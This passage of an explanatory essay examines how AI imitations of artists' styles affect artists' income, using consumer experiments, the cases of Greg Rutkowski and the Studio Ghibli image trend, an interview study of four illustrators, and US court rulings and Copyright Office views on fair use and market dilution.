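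Wang and colleagues also tested whether buyers would pay more if the artist got a share. Each print in the wall-art experiment came with a statement that the artist received nothing, a percentage of each sale, or a flat fee for letting the AI learn the style, or that the AI had used no artist's style. People preferred prints whose artist received a percentage over prints whose artist received nothing, while the effect of a flat fee could have been due to chance. They also preferred prints that used no artist's style, which suggests that some of them wanted to avoid guilt more than to reward anyone. In a separate question, 87% agreed that artists should get fair compensation when AI uses their style.

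David Schweidel, one of the researchers, told Goizueta Business School, where he teaches, that he was "honestly a bit surprised" by the result. That figure is probably the least reliable in the study, because the shop was imaginary and participants could be generous without spending any money. In Abel and Johnson's study, readers who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so when the money was real.

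A royalty could be affordable even if buyers are less generous than they say. A 10 per cent royalty on a $30 print is $3, less than the $4.67 that the style adds. But a seller who pays it will lose customers to one who doesn't, unless every seller has to pay or enough buyers care whether the artist is paid.

Many artists care less about being paid than about who profits. In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) asked 459 artists what would be a fair exchange for using their work to train a model. About half said they did not need compensation. The most common answer, from 22.8%, was that they did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either.

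### Publicity against diversion

An artist can lose commissions and licences when clients use imitations instead of her work. People can also pass off imitations as hers, and enough of them can make her own pictures hard to find in a search for her name. Each imitation that carries her name also gives her a little publicity, but Wang and colleagues warn that this exposure could dilute an artist's brand, and that the loss over a career might exceed what she would earn by licensing her work.

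Whether imitations bring an artist more commissions than she loses to them depends heavily on how often people see her name with them. Suppose an illustrator gets 30 commissions a year and loses six to imitations. People see the imitations a million times a year, and her name appears with them one time in 20. If one in 200 people who see the name look her up, and one in 100 of those hire her, the imitations bring her two or three new commissions, fewer than she lost. If her name were on every imitation, they would bring her 50, more than she could accept.

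Credit can also do harm. A generated picture posted under an artist's name looks like her work unless it is clearly labelled as machine-made. Someone who then searches for her may find mostly imitations and judge her by them. If people give up looking for her work as a result, the publicity is worth less to her. A link to her portfolio would keep the benefit and avoid the confusion, but people who post generated pictures rarely have a reason to add one.

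No published study seems to have tracked an artist's commissions, licence income or print sales before and after people began imitating her. Such a study would need access to artists' accounts and a comparison group of similar artists whom nobody imitated. Changes to the image models could help researchers measure the effect, since a name that suddenly stops working in prompts should affect the artist's income in the opposite way to one that starts working.

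### Does copying one artist do a separate harm?

*Some Thoughts on AI Art*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues in a footnote that copying a specific artist's style hurts that artist in ways that AI art in general does not. Scammers can pose as her on social media. Companies can also make products in her style without paying her or finding a good human imitator, as they once had to.

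One commenter said this was nothing new because a whole town in China already makes paintings in famous styles. The post contains a good answer, that one person can do only a limited amount of work, while a trained model can disrupt a whole market.

The commenter who called styles good substitutes for one another agreed that copying an artist's style is a bigger problem than reproducing her old pictures, because a client would normally have to go to her for new pictures in that style. But the commenter thought competition from every other style was a bigger problem still, and added that the most popular look online seems to be hyperrealism, which nobody can claim to own.

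The shopping experiments offer rough evidence that the commenter is probably right about casual buyers. The average gain of $4.67 is about a seventh of $32, the middle of the price range for the prints, so these buyers seem to value a generated print mostly for things other than the artist's style. But Mucha's style added far more to a T-shirt, and an artist whose look people want that much has something extra to lose. The experiments also recruited ordinary shoppers rather than the artists' followers, who would probably care more about the style.

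Impersonation is a clearer case of separate harm because it doesn't depend on whether styles are substitutes. The buyer wants this artist's work and believes she is getting it. Another commenter had heard only rumours of accounts that copy an artist's style and claim to be the artist, but pointed out that impostors, who could once only repost existing pictures, can now post new ones. These are harder to expose because no earlier version exists. Matty Burnham's experience with an impostor on Pinterest shows that at least the worry about fake accounts was justified.

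One commenter, more concerned with audiences than with artists, called art made without people a complete win for society that would put only a few people out of work for a short time. Someone replied that people who enjoy art also become attached to the artists who make it. If so, audiences also lose something when an artist gives up, though this attachment doesn't help an artist whose name viewers never learn.

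### Greg Rutkowski

Rutkowski paints fantasy scenes for Dungeons & Dragons, Magic: The Gathering, and video games such as *Horizon Forbidden West*. Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reports that his name had appeared in 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts, at least roughly ten times as many as Picasso's or van Gogh's.

When people began using Greg Rutkowski's name in prompts for AI image generators, he at first thought it might be a good way to reach new audiences. Then he searched for his name to see whether one of his pictures had been published, and found work that carried his name but wasn't his. According to Hyperallergic, images falsely credited to him were making his real pictures hard to find in searches.

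In a later interview, Creative Bloq's *It's terrifying*, Rutkowski said that some generators had made his name a "default prompt", which users could add with a click to get impressive results. Many of those users probably wanted a dramatic picture rather than a Rutkowski in particular, and would never have hired him. The 93,000 prompts are therefore a poor measure of lost sales, but a better one of the damage to his search results. Any picture posted under his name makes his own work harder to find, whatever its maker wanted. Some users signed the pictures as his, which confused his fans.

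Rutkowski takes 20 to 40 hours over an illustration, and he told Creative Bloq that he felt shocked and anxious about the future. But he was still working for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic, where he said art directors "appreciate a human hand". Fans of Dungeons & Dragons also collect original art and follow artists' careers. Loyal clients seem to be protecting him for now. Neither interview gives figures for his fees, commissions or print sales, so it is unclear whether his income has changed.

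He also predicted that nobody would want to own a print of an AI-generated picture. The wall-art experiment suggests otherwise, since its shoppers chose among such prints and on average preferred those in a named artist's style.

The makers of Stable Diffusion later stopped artists' names from working in prompts, but Creative Bloq reports that this made little difference. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 report that users had brought Rutkowski's style back. Blocking a name may therefore reduce casual use without stopping a determined imitator.

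### Studio Ghibli

The Ghibli-style images of March 2025 come closest to a public test of how publicity affects an artist, because they spread suddenly and people knew whose style they were in. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait. OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists did not apply to studios, although Hayao Miyazaki, the co-founder most closely associated with Ghibli's look, is alive.

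Montclair State University's *Ghibli AI Trend Social Media Analysis* (2025) found that searches for "Ghibli AI" rose by 900%. Negative posts outnumbered positive ones by about six to one, and many of them raised concerns about authenticity and ethics. Joy was still the most consistent emotion in the posts, so people evidently enjoyed the pictures even while disapproving of them.

Miyazaki's 1997 film *Princess Mononoke* returned to American cinemas that same week. Cartoon Brew reports that it made an estimated $4 million from 330 screens in its first weekend, or $12,134 a screen. The next-highest average in the top ten was $4,664. This is not clear evidence that the images drew audiences. Animation Magazine's *GKIDS’ 4K Re-Release of ‘Princess Mononoke’ Rules IMAX Theaters* (2025) calls the timing a coincidence, and the distributor, GKIDS, had scheduled the film to mark the studio's 40th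 anniversary.

The later figures also make a publicity effect look doubtful. Hazra reports in Anime News Network that half of the opening weekend's takings came on the Friday, and that the second weekend brought in $617,342 from 630 cinemas, less than $1,000 each. Takings are concentrated early like this when devoted fans rush to see a film they already love. New viewers who had discovered Ghibli through the images would probably have kept coming for longer.

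The 2026 re-release of *Kiki's Delivery Service* made $1.1 million on 249 screens, according to SlashFilm's *A Beloved Studio Ghibli Anime Classic Returned To The Top 10*. That is about $4,400 a screen, a little over a third of what *Princess Mononoke* made per screen. The gap could reflect the generated images, the films themselves, or *Kiki* opening on the weekend of the Oscars.

Annual figures are more useful for detecting a loss. *A decade in, Studio Ghibli Fest keeps growing* (Coyle, 2026) reports ticket sales for a yearly season of Ghibli films in American cinemas.

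| Year | Films | Ticket sales | Sales per film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | $5 million | $1.0 million |
| 2024 | 14 | $16.4 million | $1.2 million |
| 2025 | 8 | $10.6 million | $1.3 million |

Sales per film were about 13% higher in 2025 than in 2024. The organisers may have kept the most popular titles when they shortened the programme, so the rise doesn't show that the images helped, but it does make a large loss of interest unlikely. Ghibli's parent company, Nippon Television, also had record sales and profit in the year to March 2026. Quartr's *Nippon Television (9404) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists Ghibli among the businesses that contributed to these results but gives no figure for the studio.

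Studio Ghibli could be unharmed because a Ghibli-style portrait of someone's dog doesn't serve the same purpose as a two-hour film. If anyone lost sales, it was probably artists who draw customers' portraits in a similar style, but nobody seems to have counted their orders.

Studio Ghibli was relaxed about AI images in its style. Goro Miyazaki, a director there and Hayao's son, told Bloomberg, "We didn't think much of it," and said it would become a problem if somebody made a lot of money from it, according to GamesRadar+'s *Studio Ghibli is "not feeling negative" about the AI Ghibli filter trend*. His view is close to that of the artists who told Lovato and colleagues that they minded companies profiting. Ghibli's chairman, Toshio Suzuki, turned down interviews about the trend in 2025 because he expected people to get bored of it, according to Zotomayor's (2026) *Studio Ghibli producer ignored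 the "Ghibli-style" AI art trend*. Suzuki also believes that anyone with a little knowledge can see through the imitations.

A studio with forty years of films to sell can wait out a fad more easily than a freelancer with rent to pay. Ticket sales also don't show whether the *One Piece* director was right to complain that the images treated Ghibli cheaply, because viewers could keep buying tickets while finding the look a little less special. Nobody seems to have asked the same viewers how they felt about the look before and after the trend.

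### What four illustrators saw in their imitations

*Copying style, Extracting value* looks closely at illustrators, the people most likely to lose commissions. The researchers trained a separate version of Stable Diffusion for each of four professional illustrators in New York, using 30 of that illustrator's pictures. Each illustrator spent two to three hours generating pictures with their own model, then looked at pictures from the others' models.

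All four illustrators found the imitations of their work unconvincing as a whole, though they recognised colours, shading and patches of texture. One said she would use one texture for grass and another for rocks, and the model had mixed them. Another never draws animals, so her model had no examples to work from when someone asked it for a zoo. For these artists, a style includes what they choose to draw and how they think about the subject, as well as the finish.

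The illustrators were much more impressed by imitations of each other's work than by imitations of their own. "They got him," one said of a colleague's model. One illustrator felt that the images in her style lacked the joy she takes in drawing a single line, while another, who didn't know her work well, was startled by how well the model had captured her brushwork. Close friends were better at spotting mistakes. A client usually knows an illustrator's work less well than her friends do, so the client would probably judge an imitation more as the impressed colleague did.

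None of the four worried about losing their jobs to such models. They thought good work depends on taste, and one pointed out that the model "can only reproduce what has already been done", whereas her style changes with each difficult job. This is a good reason to keep hiring her, but only for clients who want something she hasn't done before.

The study probably did not include the most worried illustrators. The researchers approached seven people, and two of the three who refused said it would be too confronting to see a machine easily reproduce their life's work. One of the researchers had worked as an illustrator and recruited the participants from his own contacts. The study used an early model, and a current one might impress the participants more.

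Artists' accounts of their clients show harm that sales figures could miss. One artist's client wanted 30 pictures and an animation in two weeks, listed the features it liked in her older work, and asked her to apply them to new subjects. She felt the client was "prompting me like an AI". She still had the job, but on worse terms, because the client's idea of what was reasonable had changed.

Clients also took artists' styles without credit long before image generators existed. Design studios collect pictures from the web into moodboards, often with no record of who made them, and have employees copy a freelancer's style to avoid paying her fee. These imitations give the artist no publicity. A generator makes the practice cheaper, and the finished advertisement still won't mention her.

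### Famous and little-known, living and dead

Typing a little-known artist's name is not enough to imitate their style, so most little-known illustrators probably compete with generated pictures in general rather than with imitations of their own style. If someone does imitate an illustrator with 200 pictures online, the imitations could quickly outnumber her own pictures, and she may lack the loyal clients and collectors who still support Rutkowski.

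A little-known artist has more to gain from publicity than a famous one. Hollie Mengert's name became more widely known after somebody trained a model on her work, but that was because journalists covered the dispute, which they will not do for every illustrator. A famous studio like Ghibli gets publicity more reliably because people recognise its style without a credit.

Imitations can't take commissions from a dead artist or be mistaken for the artist's new work, which is a good reason for OpenAI to treat living artists differently. They can still take sales from authorised prints and licensed goods, and that loss falls on whoever owns the rights or sells the prints. Mucha, who died in 1939, had the most valuable name in the T-shirt experiment. Buyers of those hypothetical shirts might otherwise have chosen one with a real Mucha on it, but the experiment didn't offer any.

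## Whether copyright law counts the lost value as harm

An artist cannot sue people merely for competing with her, so a fall in her fees gives her no legal claim by itself. In the United States, her claim is that developers copied her pictures to train a generator, because copyright gives her control over who copies them. The developers answer that their copying is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. A judge deciding whether the exception applies must consider how the copying affects the value of the pictures.

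The Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the copier used, and the effect on "the potential market for or value of" the work. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that developers usually do well on purpose, because a program that can generate almost anything serves a very different purpose from the works it learned from. Judges call such a use transformative. An artist will then generally lose unless she wins decisively on the market effect, which the Supreme Court has called the most important factor.

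The Supreme Court has held that lost value counts as harm only when people use the new work in place of the original. If a cruel parody makes everyone dislike a song, the songwriter's loss does not count, because nobody is playing the parody instead of the song. By that reasoning, a court can count a fall in an original's comparative value, when a buyer takes an imitation instead. A fall in absolute value is harder to count. If collectors tired of an artist's look because imitations had made it commonplace, and they bought nothing in its place, the loss might not count.

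### A copy, a fee and a rival

Training could harm the market for a work in three ways, according to Judge Chhabria. The first is that the model might reproduce the work, so that people use the copy instead of buying the original. Courts readily count this as harm, but the argument failed in *Kadrey*, where thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its language model, Llama, on their books. Neither side's expert testified that Llama could repeat more than 50 words of any of the books. The argument is stronger against image generators, which can produce a near-duplicate of a whole picture, but it doesn't cover a new picture that only imitates an artist's style.

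The artist might also lose the fee a developer would have paid for permission to train on her pictures. Chhabria refused to count this loss because the argument is circular. Anyone who copies without paying has deprived the owner of a fee, so if the fee counted, the owner would always win on this factor. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a May 2025 report on AI training, the U.S. Copyright Office said the fee should count wherever a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop. It pointed to deals such as OpenAI's with the image library Shutterstock. Even if courts agreed, one illustrator's share would probably be small, because a general model learns from billions of pictures.

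Finally, the model might generate large numbers of new works that compete with the originals without copying any protected work. Lawyers call this harm market dilution. Imitations of an artist's style cause this kind of harm, and judges disagree about whether it counts under copyright law.

### Whether a style can belong to anyone

Artists need the theory of market dilution because they usually cannot sue over the imitations themselves. Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, but anyone may use its ideas or general style of drawing. In 2020, for example, a federal court in Michigan rejected a plaintiff's claim to own a copyright in the anime style.

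The legal scholar Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, argues that the slogan "you can't copyright style" is at best meaningless and more likely wrong. He defines a style as a combination of expressive choices. A particular combination may belong to an artist even though no single choice in it does, such as a thick outline or a muted palette, just as a paragraph can belong to its author although anyone can use the words in it. Sobel also documents cases in which judges found protected expression in a group of the plaintiff's works taken together, rather than comparing one work with one other.

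Sobel's main example is Hollie Mengert, whose illustrations he sets beside pictures from the model that Ogbogu Kalu trained on her work. The compositions differ, but the overall look is much the same. To decide whether one picture infringes another, a judge asks whether the two are substantially similar. The judge breaks each picture into its elements to exclude the unprotected ones, and also judges the overall impression by intuition. Style is the hardest part of a picture to break down but the easiest to respond to intuitively, so two judges could reach opposite results on Mengert's and Kalu's pictures. Sobel points out that developers build image generators to reproduce exactly this kind of similarity.

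Sobel describes what courts have done and does not say that artists should have more control over their styles. The Copyright Office agrees that copying a style may sometimes capture protected elements of a work. An artist may therefore have a claim when an imitation closely follows their characteristic combinations, but has little basis for one when a client generated something in the same general manner.

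Similarity can be hard to prove. In July 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a freelance artist's claims that Hachette Book Group had used AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his copyrighted art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The judge held that he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. The headline suggests that he may be able to try again. But if a publisher can get a suitable cover that doesn't resemble any one work too closely, the illustrator loses a job and has no claim over the cover itself.

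### The Copyright Office's theory

The Copyright Office endorsed the theory of market dilution in its May 2025 report, while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". It reasoned that the Copyright Act refers to any effect on the potential market, and that AI systems generate work so fast and in such quantity that they could dilute the market for works of the same kind. An author would face more competition for each sale, and audiences would find it harder to discover her work. The Office argued that if thousands of generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written romances that the model learned from.

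The office applied the same reasoning to style. It accepted that copyright does not protect style as a separate element, but said that imitations can still harm a creator's market when training on her work made them possible. It cited the Studio Ghibli images, which it thought could undermine the studio's chances to sell licences. One member of the public, Boni Alimagno, told the office that an artist whose body of work trains a generator ends up "in competition with themselves".

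This approach would give artists some indirect protection for their styles. An artist could not stop a person from drawing like her, or a company from using a generator trained without copyrighted pictures. But if a developer copied her pictures to train a generator, the harm from its imitations would count against the developer, even if the imitations themselves were lawful. Meta objected that generating works of the same type is not the kind of substitution that copyright law counts as harm. The game-art company Scenario warned that such a broad test could in effect ban the technology.

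Courts do not have to follow the Copyright Office, and its report on generative AI has less authority than usual because the office released it as a "pre-publication" version. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025) notes that no final version had appeared by July 2025, after the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden.

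### Two judges in the same week

Six weeks after the report, two judges on the same California court ruled on market dilution within two days of each other, both in cases about books and language models.

Judge William Alsup rejected the theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He assumed that training Anthropic's models would lead to an explosion of works competing with the authors' books, but held that this made no difference. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing writers. In his view, the Copyright Act exists to advance original works, not to protect authors from competition. He also refused to count lost training fees as harm.

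Alsup left two arguments open. Nobody had accused Anthropic's models of giving the public copies or close knockoffs of the authors' books, and he said a case with such evidence would be different. He also held that Anthropic's pirated copies had displaced sales of the books, copy for copy, and ordered a trial over them. The second ruling would help few illustrators, since a developer who downloads a picture that anyone can view for free has not avoided buying it.

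In *Kadrey*, Chhabria called the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write "inapt", because no child who learns to write can turn out countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He accepted that people who buy a generated romance instead of a human-written one have substituted one for the other, even if the two share no text. He expected the harm to vary, with generated books probably taking few readers from Agatha Christie but possibly preventing the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to keep writing. He named images among the markets most at risk, because a model that generates high-quality pictures on demand could greatly reduce people's incentive to make them.

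The authors still lost because their complaint had not mentioned dilution, and their evidence for it was a brief passage in one expert's report about AI-generated books on Amazon. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books, and the authors had no figures to rebut this. Chhabria conceded that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality". He also stressed that the ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and said that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win.

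### How far the *Ross* ruling reaches

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) explains that Thomson Reuters sued a start-up called Ross Intelligence in 2020. Ross had trained a search engine for lawyers on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of points of law on Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The appeals court upheld a ruling that this was not fair use.

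The ruling it upheld counted more kinds of loss than either California judge would. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, reversed much of his own earlier opinion in the case. The law professor Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, highlights two of his reasons. Ross meant to build a substitute for Westlaw, and the effect on "a potential market for AI training data" was enough to show harm, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own search tools. Sag, who has argued elsewhere that market dilution should not count, thought the finding of harm might be reasonable here because Ross was a direct competitor.

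The Third Circuit wrote narrowly. It called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court expressly said the case did not involve generative AI. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) quotes the court's description of Ross's use as "minimally transformative, at best". A program that generates new pictures has a much better claim to be transformative than Ross's search engine, which was built to rival Westlaw.

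Campaigners disagree about what will follow from the ruling. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it should concern generative AI companies facing lawsuits. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), from a group that favours broad fair use, argues that the court did the doctrine a disservice. Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted that headnotes are less creative than most works in the generative AI cases, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly.

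The Ross case could still help artists. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* explains that Ross's search engine gave users court opinions, not headnotes. The courts therefore found harm even though the product did not give users copies of the material it was trained on. An artist could make the same argument about a model trained on her pictures to sell new ones. Her argument would be weaker against a general model, which most people use for other things. The ruling also does not bind the courts in New York and California, where the largest generative AI cases are.

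### The cases still to come

In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is hearing combined lawsuits by newspapers, publishers and authors, including George R.R. Martin, against OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that outsiders have filed 56 briefs, probably a record for a copyright case at this level. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither side. At least 44 discuss market dilution, and only the market for training licences drew more comment. The Copyright Alliance's brief cites recent licensing deals, such as one between Getty Images and the AI search company Perplexity. The lawsuits are about text, but illustrators will be able to cite whatever Stein decides about dilution.

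The case closest to an illustrator's situation is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which a group of artists filed in California in January 2023. They are suing the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, along with DeviantArt and the AI company Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives the new timetable. The first expert reports from both sides are due on 8 December 2026. On 29 September 2027, Judge William Orrick will hear arguments on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether he can decide any of the case without a trial. He does not expect to allow further delays, but he has not set a trial date.

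The artists are pursuing copyright claims against all four companies. They also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which prohibits falsely suggesting that someone endorses a product. That law may fit the injury to an artist like Greg Rutkowski better than copyright law does, because his name appeared on pictures he never made.

### A new kind of harm or ordinary competition

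The best argument for counting dilution as harm rests on scale. One novel that resembles another takes few of its readers, and courts have sensibly ignored that effect. But a single model can generate millions of competing works, which no earlier copying technology could do, and the Supreme Court has said that fair use should adapt to significant changes in technology. Copyright exists to give people a reason to create. If training on their work removes that reason, Chhabria argued, judges should not ignore the harm just because it has never mattered in a case before.

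Opponents reply that the harm may be real but not the kind copyright is meant to prevent. In its brief in the OpenAI case, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels. She has no right to keep other romances off the market if they copy nothing from hers, even if readers buy them. The Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that a rule made for AI would not stay limited to AI. Buyers may also gain more from cheap pictures than artists lose.

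An artist has a complaint because the developer copied her pictures to build a competing product. The scale of the competition is not enough on its own, since a generator trained only on out-of-copyright pictures could also flood the market, and no artist could object. Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren is also poor here because, as the Copyright Office points out, a student has to buy or borrow books and cannot copy a whole library to learn from it. Still, a student who bought one print and learned to imitate its style would owe the artist nothing for the jobs he took from her, and a developer who bought a print of every picture could flood the market with the same imitations.

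The case for counting the loss is strongest against a model trained to compete with particular artists. In a footnote, Chhabria suggested that training a model for the purpose of making competing works could be less transformative than training a general one. The Copyright Office says much the same of an image model further trained on a popular animated series to generate its characters. Kalu's model of Mengert's style is close to this kind of model. General models can imitate artists too, but their developers can point to many other uses.

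### What an artist would have to prove

A developer who claims fair use has to prove it, so in principle an artist needs no evidence of her own. In *Kadrey*, however, once Meta had offered evidence that sales were unaffected, the plaintiffs had to answer it. Judge Chhabria wrote that the issue would have gone to a jury if they had offered any evidence of market dilution that could support a verdict for them. His criticisms of their case show what evidence a court would want, and they apply to pictures with little change.

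| What a court would want to know | Evidence an illustrator could bring |
|---|---|
| Can this developer's model generate pictures that compete with hers? | Pictures made with that model from prompts people really use |
| Do those pictures compete for her particular buyers? | Former clients' records of what they used instead |
| How much has she lost, or will she lose? | Her fees and sales before and after, compared with those of similar artists whom the model imitates badly |
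| How much would she have lost if the model had not trained on copyrighted pictures? | Buyers' choices between its pictures and those of a model trained without them |

The market studies of commissions, stock images and bookmarks are the most useful evidence of the size of the loss, but they measured the effect of generated pictures on whole groups of artists. A court would still need evidence that the defendant's own model caused the loss. The Pixiv study comes closest to providing it, because it followed the launch of one company's generator, but it has no data on income.

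It is harder to work out how much of the loss would have happened anyway. Chhabria held that the right comparison is with a world in which developers trained models only on works that were free to use, not a world without models. Suppose the artist with 100 possible buyers earned £2,500 from a picture before generators existed, and a generator has cut this to £500. If a generator trained only on out-of-copyright pictures would have cut it to £1,250, only £750 of her £2,000 loss results from training on copyrighted work. The better the generators developers can build without copyrighted pictures, the less of an artist's loss counts as harm under copyright law.

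The artists best able to sue may also have the weakest evidence of harm. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were mostly famous novelists, whose readers want their books in particular. Rutkowski still has loyal clients, and Ghibli's films still sell tickets. A little-known illustrator has probably lost a larger share of her income, but she may not be able to pay for expert witnesses. Class actions exist partly to help people in her position, but in *Andersen* the companies could argue that imitations affect each artist too differently for one case to cover them all.

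Even if an artist won her copyright case outright, the value of her work might not recover. Chhabria expected that most developers who lost such cases would pay for licences and continue training. The artist would then receive a fee, but buyers could still get an imitation for almost nothing, so they would be willing to pay no more for her original than before the ruling.
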